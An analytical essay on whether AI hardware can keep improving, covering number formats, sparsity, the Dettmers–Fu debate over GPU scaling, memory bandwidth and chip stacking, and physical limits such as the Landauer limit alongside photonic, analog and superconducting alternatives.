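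### How much of this engineers can repeat

Engineers could shrink transistors again and again, but they can't keep repeating the same design improvement. Merritt reports in *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post on Nvidia's own blog, that Dally says each new processor now needs newly invented "fresh ingredients".

Smaller number formats have been the largest source of past gains, but only two more halvings are possible, from 4 bits to 2 and from 2 to 1. If each made multiplication four times as fast, together they would yield a factor of 16. A factor of 4 is more realistic, because the latest halving, from 8 bits to 4, only doubled the speed. The B200 performs 10,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 20,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers. A 1-bit weight can take only two values, so a network might need many more weights to compensate, which would cancel some of the gain.

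Engineers can also represent numbers more accurately with the same number of bits. Dally favours logarithmic numbers, which store the logarithm of each value. The largest rounding error of a 4-bit logarithmic format is 9%, compared with 13% for a floating-point format and 33% for integers. Multiplication becomes easier, because the chip only has to add the logarithms, but addition becomes harder. Logarithmic numbers might make 4-bit calculation more reliable, or 3-bit calculation practical, but they don't let engineers keep halving the number of bits.

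Complex instructions offer even less room for further savings. Dally put the overhead on Nvidia's current GPUs at about 11%, so eliminating it would save at most about a tenth of the energy.

Present chips exploit sparsity by skipping two weights in four, and Dally expects future chips to skip more, and to skip zeros in the signals that pass between layers too. Developers already use a related method called mixture of experts, in which only a few parts of a model process each piece of text. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* points out that a model that leaves 87% of its weights idle at any moment needs about three times as much training data per active weight as a model that uses all of them, and that a model with 97% idle needs about six times as much. Sparsity therefore reduces the computation needed but may cause developers to run short of data sooner.

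A small Nvidia test chip performs 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with 9 trillion for the H100. TSMC made both at its 5 nm node, so the difference does not come from smaller transistors. But the comparison favours the test chip, because its figure is for 4-bit numbers, half of them zeros, while the H100's is for 8-bit numbers. The test chip was also running at its lowest voltage, and so presumably near its lowest clock speed, about a tenth of its maximum. A commercial chip running that slowly would need roughly ten times as many circuits to do the same work in the same time as one at full speed.

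In 2024 Dally expected better sparsity, number formats and data movement to improve hardware efficiency by another factor of 10. This is an Nvidia executive's forecast, but it is modest next to the 1,250-fold gain he counted over the previous 12 years. If gains continued at 81% a year, the average rate in his count, a tenfold gain would take four years, until late 2028. At 40% a year, it would take seven. Better transistors would add to this gain, and inventions nobody has thought of yet might too.

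### Dettmers's case that GPUs have peaked

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks even this is too optimistic. He is an expert on short number formats and says that Nvidia built his findings into Blackwell. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), he writes that he left the field in August 2024, partly because its returns were diminishing.

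Dettmers made his wider case in a December 2025 essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do everything people can.) He argues that steady progress in any field requires exponentially growing resources. In AI, each equal step in performance takes several times as much compute as the one before. While GPUs were improving exponentially, he says, developers could take these steps at a roughly linear cost. But GPUs "maxed out" in performance per cost around 2018, and later gains came from features that engineers could add only once, such as 16-bit numbers, tensor cores, faster memory, 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers. He says any further change to number formats would save memory but reduce speed, or the reverse.

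Dettmers still sees room to improve how data centres connect GPUs into larger systems, but expects it to run out in 2026 or 2027. He gives scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years" before further steps become physically infeasible. He also rejects the idea that a superintelligent AI could rescue hardware progress. He thinks it would fill small gaps in existing designs but could not speed up the development, manufacture and testing of new memory chips.

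The 2018 date is hard to defend. By Epoch AI's measure, Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in 2025, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 of 2016. The V100 of 2017 was about six times as fast as the P100. Unless the V100 was also cheaper than the P100, the GB300 is at least six times as cost-effective as the V100, so performance per dollar kept rising well after 2018. Two of the features on Dettmers's list, 16-bit numbers and tensor cores, also came before 2018.

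His claim about where the later gains came from is better supported. Peak speed rose 160-fold from the V100 to the B200. By Dally's figures, shorter number formats account for a factor of 8, sparsity for 2 and the second die for 2. Together these give a factor of 32, leaving a factor of 5 for better transistors and everything else. Someone who expects the old pace to continue has to name the features that will come next, and Dally's own list comes to a factor of 10.

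Dettmers's point about cost is weaker, because better chips account for only part of the past growth in compute. Dally estimates that the compute used to train a leading model rose ten-millionfold in 12 years, while a single GPU became 5,000 times faster. The remaining factor of 2,000 came mostly from using more chips, so developers' costs were already growing exponentially during the period that Dettmers describes as cheap. If GPUs stopped improving, each further increase in compute would be more expensive, but that alone would not end scaling within two years.

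### Fu's reply and the speed that programs leave unused

Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises a reply that Dan Fu published within a week. Fu is a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and leads Together AI's work on kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a GPU. He argues that developers use existing chips inefficiently. Training runs for leading models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often reach only about 20% utilisation, and systems that answer users' questions are often below 10%. He adds that models lag behind hardware, because the models of late 2025 were trained on older chips and developers had barely begun to use clusters of 100,000 or more of the newest ones.

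Training that runs at 20% utilisation would be five times faster with perfect software. No real program reaches 100%, but 40% to 50% is a plausible target and would make training 2 to 2.5 times faster. Fu also expects developers to train with 4-bit numbers, which would double the peak speed compared with 8-bit training. Together, the two improvements would make training four to five times faster, which equals three and a half to four years of chip progress at Epoch AI's rate of one doubling every 1.7 years. With perfect utilisation, training would be 10 times faster, which equals between five and six years of progress.

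The 20% figure depends on the choice of peak speed. In an announcement quoted by the forum writer Vladimir Nesov, Meta reported that it trained its largest Llama 4 model at 390 trillion operations per second per GPU, using 8-bit numbers. If the GPUs were H100s, that is 20% of their 8-bit peak but 39% of their 16-bit peak. The 8-bit peak is the right comparison for an 8-bit run, but the chip may not be able to sustain it. The research firm SemiAnalysis notes that an H100 hits its power limit before reaching 2,000 trillion operations per second. Better software cannot recover the part of the gap caused by this power limit.

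Low utilisation can also support Dettmers's argument that chipmakers can easily add arithmetic circuits, but that these are useless if memory cannot supply data fast enough. If poorly written kernels cause most of the idle time, better software would recover it, as Fu argues. But if the circuits are waiting for memory, the peak speed was never fully available, and only better memory or different algorithms will help. Waiting for memory probably explains much of the very low utilisation when models answer questions, so 5% utilisation there doesn't mean that a 20-fold gain is within reach.

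Some analysts expect much more from software than Fu's figures imply. In *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Patel argues that designing models, kernels and chips together can turn a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold one. His example is DeepSeek, which shaped parts of its model to suit Nvidia's H100 generation. A hundredfold gain would take almost seven doublings. Even raising utilisation from 20% to 100% would provide only a little over two, so the rest would have to come from changes to the models and chips.

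The headroom Fu describes is also a one-off gain, since utilisation cannot exceed 100%. His reply therefore pushes back the date when a lack of further GPU improvements would slow AI research, but doesn't refute the claim that GPUs will run out of improvements. AI systems may already be helping to use up the headroom. In a debate with Dettmers on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026), Fu said AI agents had become good enough to help write GPU kernels, which he considers one of the hardest programming tasks.

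### Chips and models in 2026

The latest price data support Fu. According to Epoch AI, the chips that companies bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those they bought in 2024, because buyers switched to Blackwell. By the end of 2025, Blackwell chips made up 79% of the spending in Epoch AI's data. But progress comes in bursts. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to the middle of 2024, so one good generation is weak evidence about the next. Dally gave the same total, 5,000, in November 2024 and in the talk published in June 2026. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, began shipping in August 2026, according to HotHardware, too late to be included in Epoch AI's data.

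AI models also kept improving in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June, is well ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. This fits Fu's view that models were still catching up with the hardware, but better training methods could also explain it. It does not contradict Dettmers either, since his forecast of one or two more years of scaling runs until the end of 2027. Developers will probably not train their largest models on Rubin before 2027, so Rubin's effect on AI progress will become visible only around the time his forecast ends.

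## Stacked chips and the cost of moving data

The arithmetic circuits on an AI chip are often idle because data reaches them too slowly. When a language model writes an answer for a single user, the chip may use less than 1% of its peak speed. Smaller transistors would do little to fix this, so engineers are moving memory closer to the processor, mostly by stacking circuits in layers. Stacking also fits more transistors into the same area without shrinking them. This makes it an obvious candidate to succeed transistor scaling, which sceptics argue has no successor.

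### Operations per byte

A processor has room for only a little data in its own SRAM. The rest is on separate chips of DRAM, which is denser and cheaper. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data that can move between memory and processor each second, has grown much more slowly than calculation speed. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that Nvidia's GPUs became 80 times faster on 64-bit numbers between 2012 and 2022, while their bandwidth grew 17-fold. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) reports that peak calculation speed rose 60,000-fold over 20 years, while DRAM bandwidth rose 100-fold.

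Moving data also takes energy. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) estimates that fetching 64 bits from DRAM takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, roughly a thousand times as much as an arithmetic operation on the chip.

Slow memory holds a chip back only if the chip does too little work on each byte it fetches. The break-even point is a simple ratio:

break-even operations per byte = peak speed ÷ memory bandwidth

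Nvidia's B200 performs about 5,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers without sparsity. Blackwell chips such as the B200 have eight stacks of memory, each of which can deliver at most 1,254 gigabytes per second by Ma and Patterson's figures, or about 10 trillion bytes per second in total. To run at full speed, the chip therefore has to perform about 500 operations for each byte it fetches from memory.

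Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip reads all the model's weights and uses each one for one multiplication and one addition. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights, which take up 70 gigabytes at one byte each. When the chip serves one user, it performs two operations per byte, so its utilisation cannot exceed 0.4%. Reading 70 gigabytes takes 7 milliseconds, which limits the user to about 140 tokens per second however fast the arithmetic is.

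Companies get more out of their chips by serving many users at once, because the chip fetches each weight once and applies it to every user's next token. With 250 users it performs 500 operations per byte, which in theory is enough for full utilisation. But the chip must also read each user's key-value cache, a record of the conversation so far that saves the model from processing it again. Patel and Singh calculate that this cache takes 1.3 gigabytes for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens with Llama 3 70B. For 250 users the caches add up to 325 gigabytes, almost five times as much as the weights. This lowers the chip's work to about 90 operations per byte and keeps utilisation below 20%. So much data needs several chips, but spreading it across them does not change the ratio of operations to bytes. At 128,000 tokens each cache takes 43 gigabytes, and serving more users doesn't help, because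 each has a separate cache.

These figures are theoretical ceilings, not measurements, but they fit Fu's statement that utilisation is often below 10% when models answer questions.

Training is different because the chip processes thousands of tokens at once. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns takes about 2n³ operations, but the chip only has to read two matrices and write one, or 3n² numbers. If n is 8,192 and each number takes up one byte, the chip performs about 5,500 operations per byte, 11 times the break-even value. Real programs fetch some numbers more than once, which lowers this ratio, but the margin is large and grows with the size of the matrices.

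### Memory stacked beside the processor

Every leading AI chip already uses one form of stacking, high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers stack as many as 16 DRAM dies, connect them with vertical wires through the silicon, and place several of these stacks next to the processor. The short distance allows thousands of connections. The table uses the maximum speeds that Ma and Patterson list for each generation of memory, so actual chips may be somewhat slower.

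| Nvidia GPU | Memory generation | Stacks | Per stack (GB/s) | Total (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | HBM2 (2016) | 4 | 307 | 1.2 |
| A100 | HBM2E (2019) | 5 | 461 | 2.3 |
| H100 | HBM3 (2022) | 5 | 819 | 4.1 |
| B100 | HBM3E (2023) | 8 | 1,254 | 10.0 |
| R100 (Rubin) | HBM4 (2026) | 8 | 2,048 | 16.4 |

HBM also saves energy. An HBM4 stack delivers 41 gigabytes per second for each watt, compared with 4 for a module of DDR5, the standard memory in servers.

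This approach has two weaknesses. Memory beside a processor can connect only along the processor's edges, whose length grows more slowly than the processor's area. HBM is also getting more expensive. From 2023 to 2025, its price per gigabyte and its price per unit of bandwidth both rose 35%. Ma and Patterson attribute the increase to the difficulty of making taller stacks from denser dies. Both prices fell by about half between 2022 and 2025 for DDR4, an older standard memory.

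Manufacturers could also stack flash, the memory used in phones and solid-state drives. A stack of flash would hold 512 gigabytes, about ten times as much as HBM4, and deliver data at a similar rate. But flash takes much longer to respond and wears out with repeated writes. It would suit a model's weights, which don't change while the model is in use, but not its key-value cache, which changes with every token.

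### Memory and logic bonded face to face

Memory placed on top of a processor can connect to it across the whole surface instead of just the edges. AMD did this with a small SRAM die in 2022. According to StatNano (2022), the extra die tripled the processor's largest cache and added only four clock cycles of delay.

For DRAM, Ma and Patterson describe two designs. Engineers can put arithmetic circuits into the bottom die of an HBM stack, which leaves bandwidth unchanged but cuts power by a factor of two to three because the data travels less far. Or they can design a new stack with a wider connection, which raises bandwidth as well. The gain depends on how the dies are joined. The older method uses microbumps, tiny beads of solder. Hybrid bonding fuses the copper contacts of the two dies directly, so manufacturers can place the contacts much closer together. *Tri-Stack-PIM* (2026) describes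 hybrid bonding as providing far higher bandwidth and using less energy per transfer.

Hybrid bonding can also join two logic dies. The Chinese company Huawei began selling a phone chip built this way in September 2026. It calls the method LogicFolding and uses it to make denser chips without extreme ultraviolet lithography. Li (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*, reports Huawei's claim of 55% more transistors per unit area at the same process node. Huawei also says that, at equal performance, power fell by 66% in the AI processor, 58% in the graphics processor and 41% in the fastest general-purpose cores.

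*Huawei's "Chip Queen" Explains Why Her Chip Overtaking Plan Can Succeed* (Zhou, 2026) summarises a paper in which Huawei's head of semiconductors, He Tingbo, explains these savings. She argues that in current chips, sending signals along wires takes more energy than switching transistors. Folding a circuit into two layers shortens the average wire by 20% and some of the most important ones by 70%. Signals then arrive sooner, and engineers can use the spare time to lower the voltage. The AI processor runs at 0.7 volts instead of 0.85, which by itself saves about a third of the energy. Huawei also gave it four large cores instead of one large and two small ones, so each core can run more slowly.

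All these figures come from Huawei, and the chip may contain less folded logic than the name suggests. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, describes a teardown in which the lower die was mostly cache and input/output circuits. If so, the chip is closer to AMD's memory-on-logic design than to two layers of folded logic.

The two dies have about 50 million connections, spaced 1.5 micrometres apart. Huawei plans a spacing of 1 micrometre for 2027 and eventually 0.48, which would allow about ten times as many connections per unit area as today.

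### Transistor layers grown on one another

Manufacturers can pack vertical connections more tightly by building the second layer of transistors directly on the first than by aligning two finished dies. (The stacked transistor pairs on imec's roadmap are a related idea on a smaller scale.) But the usual way of making silicon transistors requires temperatures that would destroy the wiring underneath.

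Stanford University's *Researchers unveil groundbreaking 3D chip to accelerate AI* (2025) reports the first 3D chip from a commercial factory to show a clear gain in performance. Four American universities made it with the manufacturer SkyWater. They kept the process at or below 415°C by using carbon nanotube transistors and a memory that stores data as electrical resistance. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Technical Session at IEDM* (2025), the chip reads data and calculates four times as fast as a flat version with the same area and delay.

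In simulations, taller versions were up to 12 times as fast on AI tasks. The researchers also see a path to a 100- to 1,000-fold improvement in energy-delay product, which is the energy a calculation uses multiplied by the time it takes. A chip that uses a tenth of the energy and takes a tenth of the time is a hundredfold improvement by this measure, so the gain in speed or energy alone is smaller than the combined figure.

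SkyWater used 90 and 130 nm processes, which were state of the art in the early 2000s. The fourfold gain is relative to a flat chip made with the same processes, and the gain for a leading-edge chip might be larger or smaller.

### Wafer-sized chips

Engineers can also keep data close by making the chip wider. The limit on die size that led Nvidia to join two dies in the B200 is about 850 square millimetres, according to IEEE Spectrum's *3 Ways 3D Chip Tech Is Upending Computing* (2022). The American company Cerebras exceeds this limit by leaving the wafer in one piece and wiring together the areas that the lithography machine exposes one at a time. The largest square that fits on a standard 300 mm wafer is about 45,000 square millimetres, more than 50 times the usual limit. Data can then stay in SRAM on the same piece of silicon. Patel and Singh estimate that fetching data from separate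 DRAM takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as reading it from SRAM.

SRAM's main drawback is its limited capacity. At 0.021 square micrometres per bit, the size of TSMC's 5 nm memory cell, a gigabyte takes up about 170 square millimetres before any wiring. An ordinary chip filled entirely with SRAM would hold 5 gigabytes. A whole wafer would hold about 270 gigabytes, with no room for arithmetic circuits, and the weights of Llama 3 70B take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Ma and Patterson note that language models soon outgrew the SRAM of both Cerebras and Groq, which filled ordinary-sized chips with it, and both companies had to add external DRAM. SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking, so later process nodes will not help much.

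### Heat, yield and cost

A wafer-sized chip has a great advantage over a stack because its surface, through which it loses heat, grows along with its circuits. Ten identical stacked layers produce ten times the heat of one, and all of it has to leave through the same area.

Heat from the layer farthest from the heatsink also has to pass through all the others. The boundary next to the heatsink carries heat from every layer, the next boundary carries heat from all but one, and so on. If the layers are identical, the temperature rise across a stack of n layers is therefore proportional to 1 + 2 + … + n. That sum is 6 for three layers and 78 for twelve, so going from three layers to twelve makes the temperature rise 13 times as large.

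Rich, Demirel and colleagues find in *The Future of Cooling 3D ICs* that a stack of only four layers of AI circuits resists the flow of heat eight times as much as an advanced heatsink, so a better heatsink barely helps. They calculate that existing methods allow three layers before the chip exceeds 125°C. They propose adding thin films of diamond, which conduct heat about 500 times as well as the usual insulator, and metal columns that carry heat upwards. In an experiment, this reduced the temperature of a tiny heater from 304°C to 48°C. In simulations based on the experiment, the number of possible layers rose from three to twelve. This fourfold gain would equal only two doublings of density, or four years of Moore's law.

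A GPU with memory stacked on top can also overheat. TechRadar's *HBM-on-GPU set to power the next revolution in AI accelerators* describes an imec simulation of a GPU under four stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in which peak temperatures exceeded 140°C. Halving the clock speed cooled the chip but slowed AI training by 28%. Further changes, including cooling from both sides, brought the peak down to about 71°C.

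Engineers can also stack circuits that produce less heat. Text generation needs little arithmetic per byte, so Ma and Patterson suggest running the logic in a memory stack at a low clock speed and voltage. Huawei takes a similar view, but its results show that lower power is not always enough. One signal processor on its chip used 25% less power after folding but took up 40% less area, so it produced 24% more heat per unit of area. Zhou reports that a redesign for 2027 brings the heat per unit of area below that of the original flat circuit.

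Yield, the share of finished chips that work, falls with every bonded layer. If each bonding step succeeds 98% of the time, 80% of twelve-layer stacks survive all eleven steps. At 95%, only 57% do. Manufacturers can test individual dies before bonding, but a failed bond wastes every good die in the stack. Huawei sells its folded chip only in its most expensive phones. An analyst quoted in the Chinese news report *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝*, from IT之家, suspects that low packaging yield is the reason.

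Stacking also doesn't save silicon, whereas Moore's law was so valuable because smaller transistors need less of it. According to IT之家, Huawei's density rose from about 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre. But the new chip has two dies of about 121 square millimetres each, while an earlier Kirin chip had a single die of 122. If the density figure refers to the area the stack covers, each square millimetre of silicon now holds about 119 million transistors, and each transistor needs 30% more silicon than before. Huawei also has to pay to bond the dies.

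Adding layers to flash memory has made storage cheaper because manufacturers etch through many layers in one step. Stacking logic does not bring the same saving, since each layer needs its own patterning.

Stacking can therefore keep increasing density and reduce the energy used to move data, but it probably won't make transistors cheap again. It is only a partial successor to Moore's law, and it helps most where memory is the bottleneck.

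### The forecast that memory would hold AI back

In 2023, Asterisk described a scenario in which memory bandwidth would almost stop the growth of AI training. The best training runs reached about 60% utilisation. Asterisk attributed the other 40% to moving data in and out of memory, or about two and a half months of a six-month run. The scenario assumed that developers would let this time at most double, and that DRAM bandwidth would keep growing 30-fold every 20 years. On these assumptions, the compute used to train a model could grow at most 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. The article compared this to "getting GPT-5 in 2040".

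OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, but this proves little by itself because OpenAI can give any model that name. Estimates of training compute are better evidence. Epoch AI estimates that training compute rose from about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, released in 2023, to about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. That 25-fold increase in a little over two years is more than the scenario allowed by 2040. The companies have not published exact figures, but Epoch AI would have to have overestimated the increase eightfold for it to fit under the scenario's ceiling for 2030.

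Every GPU comes with its own memory, so a cluster with ten times as many GPUs has ten times the total memory bandwidth. Developers typically give each group of GPUs a copy of the model and a different share of the training text, so adding groups does not increase the time each GPU spends fetching weights. The GPUs do have to exchange their results, but the speed of that exchange depends on the network between them. Asterisk considered whether companies could buy more GPUs, but rejected the idea because of the time memory transfers take. The main mistake was to treat memory bandwidth as a single channel that all the data had to pass through.

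A bigger model can make better use of the same bandwidth, because larger matrices require more operations per byte. The Asterisk forecast also overlooked this effect, treating reductions in memory traffic as one-off improvements that would not keep pace with larger models.

Asterisk's estimate of bandwidth growth was also too low. *AI and Memory Wall* gives the 30-fold figure for connections between chips. Its figure for DRAM is 100-fold, which would have raised the ceilings to about 5-fold by 2030 and 50-fold by 2040. HBM improved even faster. A Rubin GPU has four times the maximum bandwidth of an H100, whose memory dates from 2022, so a single GPU passed the threefold ceiling in four years. Asterisk also doubted that heat would allow memory stacks of more than 12 layers, but the two latest generations allow 16.

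The article acknowledged that better software might loosen the memory limit by a factor of ten or more, which could let compute grow 100- to 1,000-fold by 2030. So far, events are much closer to that alternative.

Memory bandwidth limits running AI systems more seriously than training them. An AI system that does research generates long sequences of tokens as it reasons, and each token requires reading weights and caches from memory, so the number of such systems a data centre can run depends more on bandwidth than on peak speed. By the maximum figures in the table, bandwidth per GPU grew about 41% a year between the H100 and Rubin, but the price of HBM per unit of bandwidth rose from 2023 to 2025. The case that hardware limits will block self-improvement is stronger for memory bandwidth than for the peak speeds Nvidia advertises.

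## New devices and the physical limits of computing

Better designs and stacked chips still use ordinary silicon transistors, which turn energy into heat every time they switch. Physics sets a minimum for this heat, and today's AI chips produce about three million times as much. The practical limit for the present type of chip is much closer, at roughly 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100. Devices that work on other principles could pass that practical limit, but none has yet shown a clear advantage in a large AI system.

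### The Landauer limit

The minimum comes from erasing information. A bit can be 0 or 1, and erasing it leaves only one possibility. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow the number of possible states of the chip and its surroundings to fall, so the chip has to make up for the lost state by heating its surroundings. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the cost in 1961:

minimum energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

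Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature (300 kelvin), the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits.

Forethought converts this into a limit on arithmetic operations per joule. An 8-bit operation takes two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so it discards 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. One joule is then enough for at most 3 × 10^19 operations. Forethought estimates that chips in early 2025 performed about 10^13 operations per joule, which leaves room for about 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement.

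Forethought does not name the chip or number format behind the 10^13 figure. The figure fits Nvidia's B200 on 8-bit numbers, which performs 10,000 trillion operations per second at about 1,000 watts, counting the doubling from sparsity. Without sparsity, the gap is 6.8 orders of magnitude. Using the H100's 16-bit speed instead gives a gap of 7.3 orders of magnitude, but this compares 16-bit operations with an 8-bit limit.

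The assumption of ten erasures matters more. An ordinary multiplier overwrites the output of every logic gate each time it runs. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes a 4-bit multiplier with 16 AND gates and 12 adders. Each adder has two outputs, so the circuit overwrites 40 bits. The same layout for 8-bit numbers, with 64 AND gates and 56 adders, overwrites 176 bits. Assuming 176 erasures instead of ten reduces the room for improvement to about 5.2 orders of magnitude, unless engineers find ways to avoid erasing intermediate results.

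Physics also limits the total amount of computing, but that limit is too high to matter. Roberts calculates in *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion* that about 10^37 GPU servers would collapse into a black hole. At 130 kilograms each, they would weigh over 600 million times as much as the Sun.

### The nearer limit for ordinary chips

Almost all processors use CMOS, the standard technology that builds logic from complementary pairs of silicon transistors. Ho and colleagues estimate its limit by adding up the energy that transistors and wires use in one operation:

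energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (wire capacitance × wire length × wires × voltage²)

The estimates assume one wire for each transistor that switches and leave out leakage because it is negligible in most of the scenarios. The table gives the estimated range for each quantity in a fully optimised 4-bit processor, and its geometric midpoint.

| Quantity | Range | Middle |
|---|---|---|
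| Energy per transistor switch (joules) | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 | 1.7 × 10^-19 |
| Switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance (picofarads per cm) | 0.2 to 2 | 0.6 |
| Average wire length (nm) | 12.5 to 190 | 49 |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.24 |

The energy per switch is estimated at roughly 10 to 100 times the Landauer limit, because a transistor operating at the limit would make constant errors. The low estimate for the number of switches is based on a multiplier circuit with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch in each operation. In the high estimate, control circuits and other overheads raise the number of transistors tenfold, and nearly all of them switch.

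With the middle values, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules per operation, so one joule is enough for about 9 × 10^15 operations. Ho and colleagues instead drew random values from all the ranges repeatedly and obtained a typical result of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way.

The estimate uses the H100 as its baseline, which performs 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule. It assumes that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. Dividing the 4-bit limit by 16 gives a limit of 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency. The range within one standard deviation is about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

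Chipmakers have used only a little of this so far. On 16-bit numbers without sparsity, the B200 performs about 2.5 × 10^12 operations per joule, 1.8 times as many as the H100 but almost 120 times below the limit. For 4-bit operations, the gap is about 470 times, because the limit is 16 times higher than for 16-bit operations but the B200 performs only four times as many. If efficiency keeps rising by 40% a year, the rate that Epoch AI measured, chips will reach the limit in about 2038.

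Chips could stop improving much earlier, because most of the 207-fold gain depends on shorter wires and lower voltages, and the industry's plans include little of either. The 2022 IEEE roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite projects a voltage of 0.6 V, a gate pitch of 38 nm in 2037 and no fall in wire capacitance. With these values and 300 switches per operation, the formula gives only a tenfold gain over the H100. Improving at 40% a year, chips would reach that limit by about 2029.

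Computing could keep getting cheaper even after chips stop becoming more energy-efficient. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100, which sold for $30,000 in 2023, uses about $3,000 of electricity in five years. If chip prices kept falling while efficiency stayed the same, the cost of computing could fall about elevenfold before only the cost of electricity remained.

The estimate applies only to digital chips that store information as electric charge, separate memory from logic, and lose their switching energy as heat. Each proposed replacement for CMOS lacks at least one of these features.

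### Computing with light

Light can carry a signal without having to charge a wire, as an electrical signal must. Light can also be used for arithmetic. A component that lets through a set fraction of a beam multiplies the beam's brightness by that fraction, and a detector that collects several beams adds their brightness together.

But the data starts and ends in digital electronics. A chip has to convert each input to an analog voltage, use the voltage to modulate a light beam, and convert the result back. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (2026) models such systems and finds that conversion uses most of the energy unless the chip reuses each converted value many times or runs at lower precision or speed. Patel and Singh similarly write that in transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, light saves energy mainly when both the model and the number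 of inputs processed together are large.

A second problem is that many optical chips hold one matrix fixed, whereas the attention step in transformers, which relates each word to the others, multiplies two matrices that both change with every input. According to *Democratizing Electronic-Photonic AI Systems* (2026), optical processors need fundamentally new designs to handle this.

Experiments with new devices are still small. *Photonic Spiking Graph Neural Network for Energy-Efficient Structured Data Processing* (2025) cites an optical accelerator that correctly classified 95.2% of the images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that ordinary software has long classified almost perfectly.

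Light is more useful for carrying data than for computing. The American company Lightmatter has developed an optical processor, but Patel and Singh note that its recent products are overwhelmingly for communication. Its Passage M1000, announced in 2025, carries 114 trillion bits (about 14 terabytes) per second, more than the memory bandwidth of a Blackwell GPU. Optical links could therefore relieve the bandwidth shortage long before optical processors replace GPUs.

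### Analog and brain-inspired chips

Analog in-memory computing does calculations where the weights are stored, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them. The chip stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny device where two wires cross. When the chip applies voltages to the rows of this grid, the current through each device equals voltage times conductance, and the currents add up along each column. The grid therefore multiplies a whole matrix by a list of numbers in one step.

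Analog computing's weakness is precision. Electric current consists of separate electrons, whose number varies randomly by about the square root of the total. A circuit that distinguishes 16 levels, or 4 bits, therefore needs about 16² = 256 electrons, and one that distinguishes 8 bits needs about 65,000. Each extra bit of precision takes four times as much energy, while in a digital multiplier energy grows only with the square of the number of bits. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about the physical limits of brains and chips, estimates in a discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* that digital circuits start to use less energy than analog ones at around 8 bits. The move to 4-bit AI therefore helps analog chips, but they also need converters between analog and digital signals, and at least one device for every weight in the model.

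Brain-inspired chips, also called neuromorphic chips, place memory and arithmetic side by side, and some send signals only when a value changes, as neurons do. Patel and Singh report that one of them, IBM's NorthPole, is up to five times as energy-efficient as an H100 GPU at image recognition. GPUs would match that in about five years if their efficiency improved by 40% a year. Image recognition also needs much smaller models than language does, and a chip that stores all of a model's weights beside its arithmetic circuits soon runs out of space as models grow, as Cerebras and Groq found.

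### Superconducting circuits

Superconductors carry current without resistance, so superconducting wires would lose almost no energy. They must be kept very cold, however, and many superconducting circuits run at about 4 kelvin. The Landauer limit is 75 times lower at that temperature than at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, but thermodynamics requires at least 74 joules of work to move each joule of heat from 4 kelvin to 300 kelvin. With that work included, the total energy is at least the room-temperature limit, and real refrigerators need several times the theoretical minimum work. Cooling can therefore help a chip get closer to the room-temperature limit but not below it.

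Some materials superconduct in liquid nitrogen at 77 kelvin, where removing a joule of heat takes a minimum of only about 3 joules of work. Because such materials exist, the forum writer DaemonicSigil sees no reason to dismiss superconducting wires in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. Cannell considers them impractical for the foreseeable future. A complete system would also need cold memory, because fetching every weight from warm memory would again use much of the energy now needed to move data.

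### Computing with noise

Thermodynamic computers use so little energy per bit that thermal noise often flips bits, and they use these random flips in the calculation. Their basic unit is often a probabilistic bit, or p-bit, which switches randomly between 0 and 1 while its neighbours make one value more likely. Engineers choose the connections between p-bits so that good answers have low energy. The chance of finding the system in a state with energy E is proportional to e^(−E/kT), so a state with 3kT less energy turns up about 20 times as often. These computers suit generative AI, which already draws random samples.

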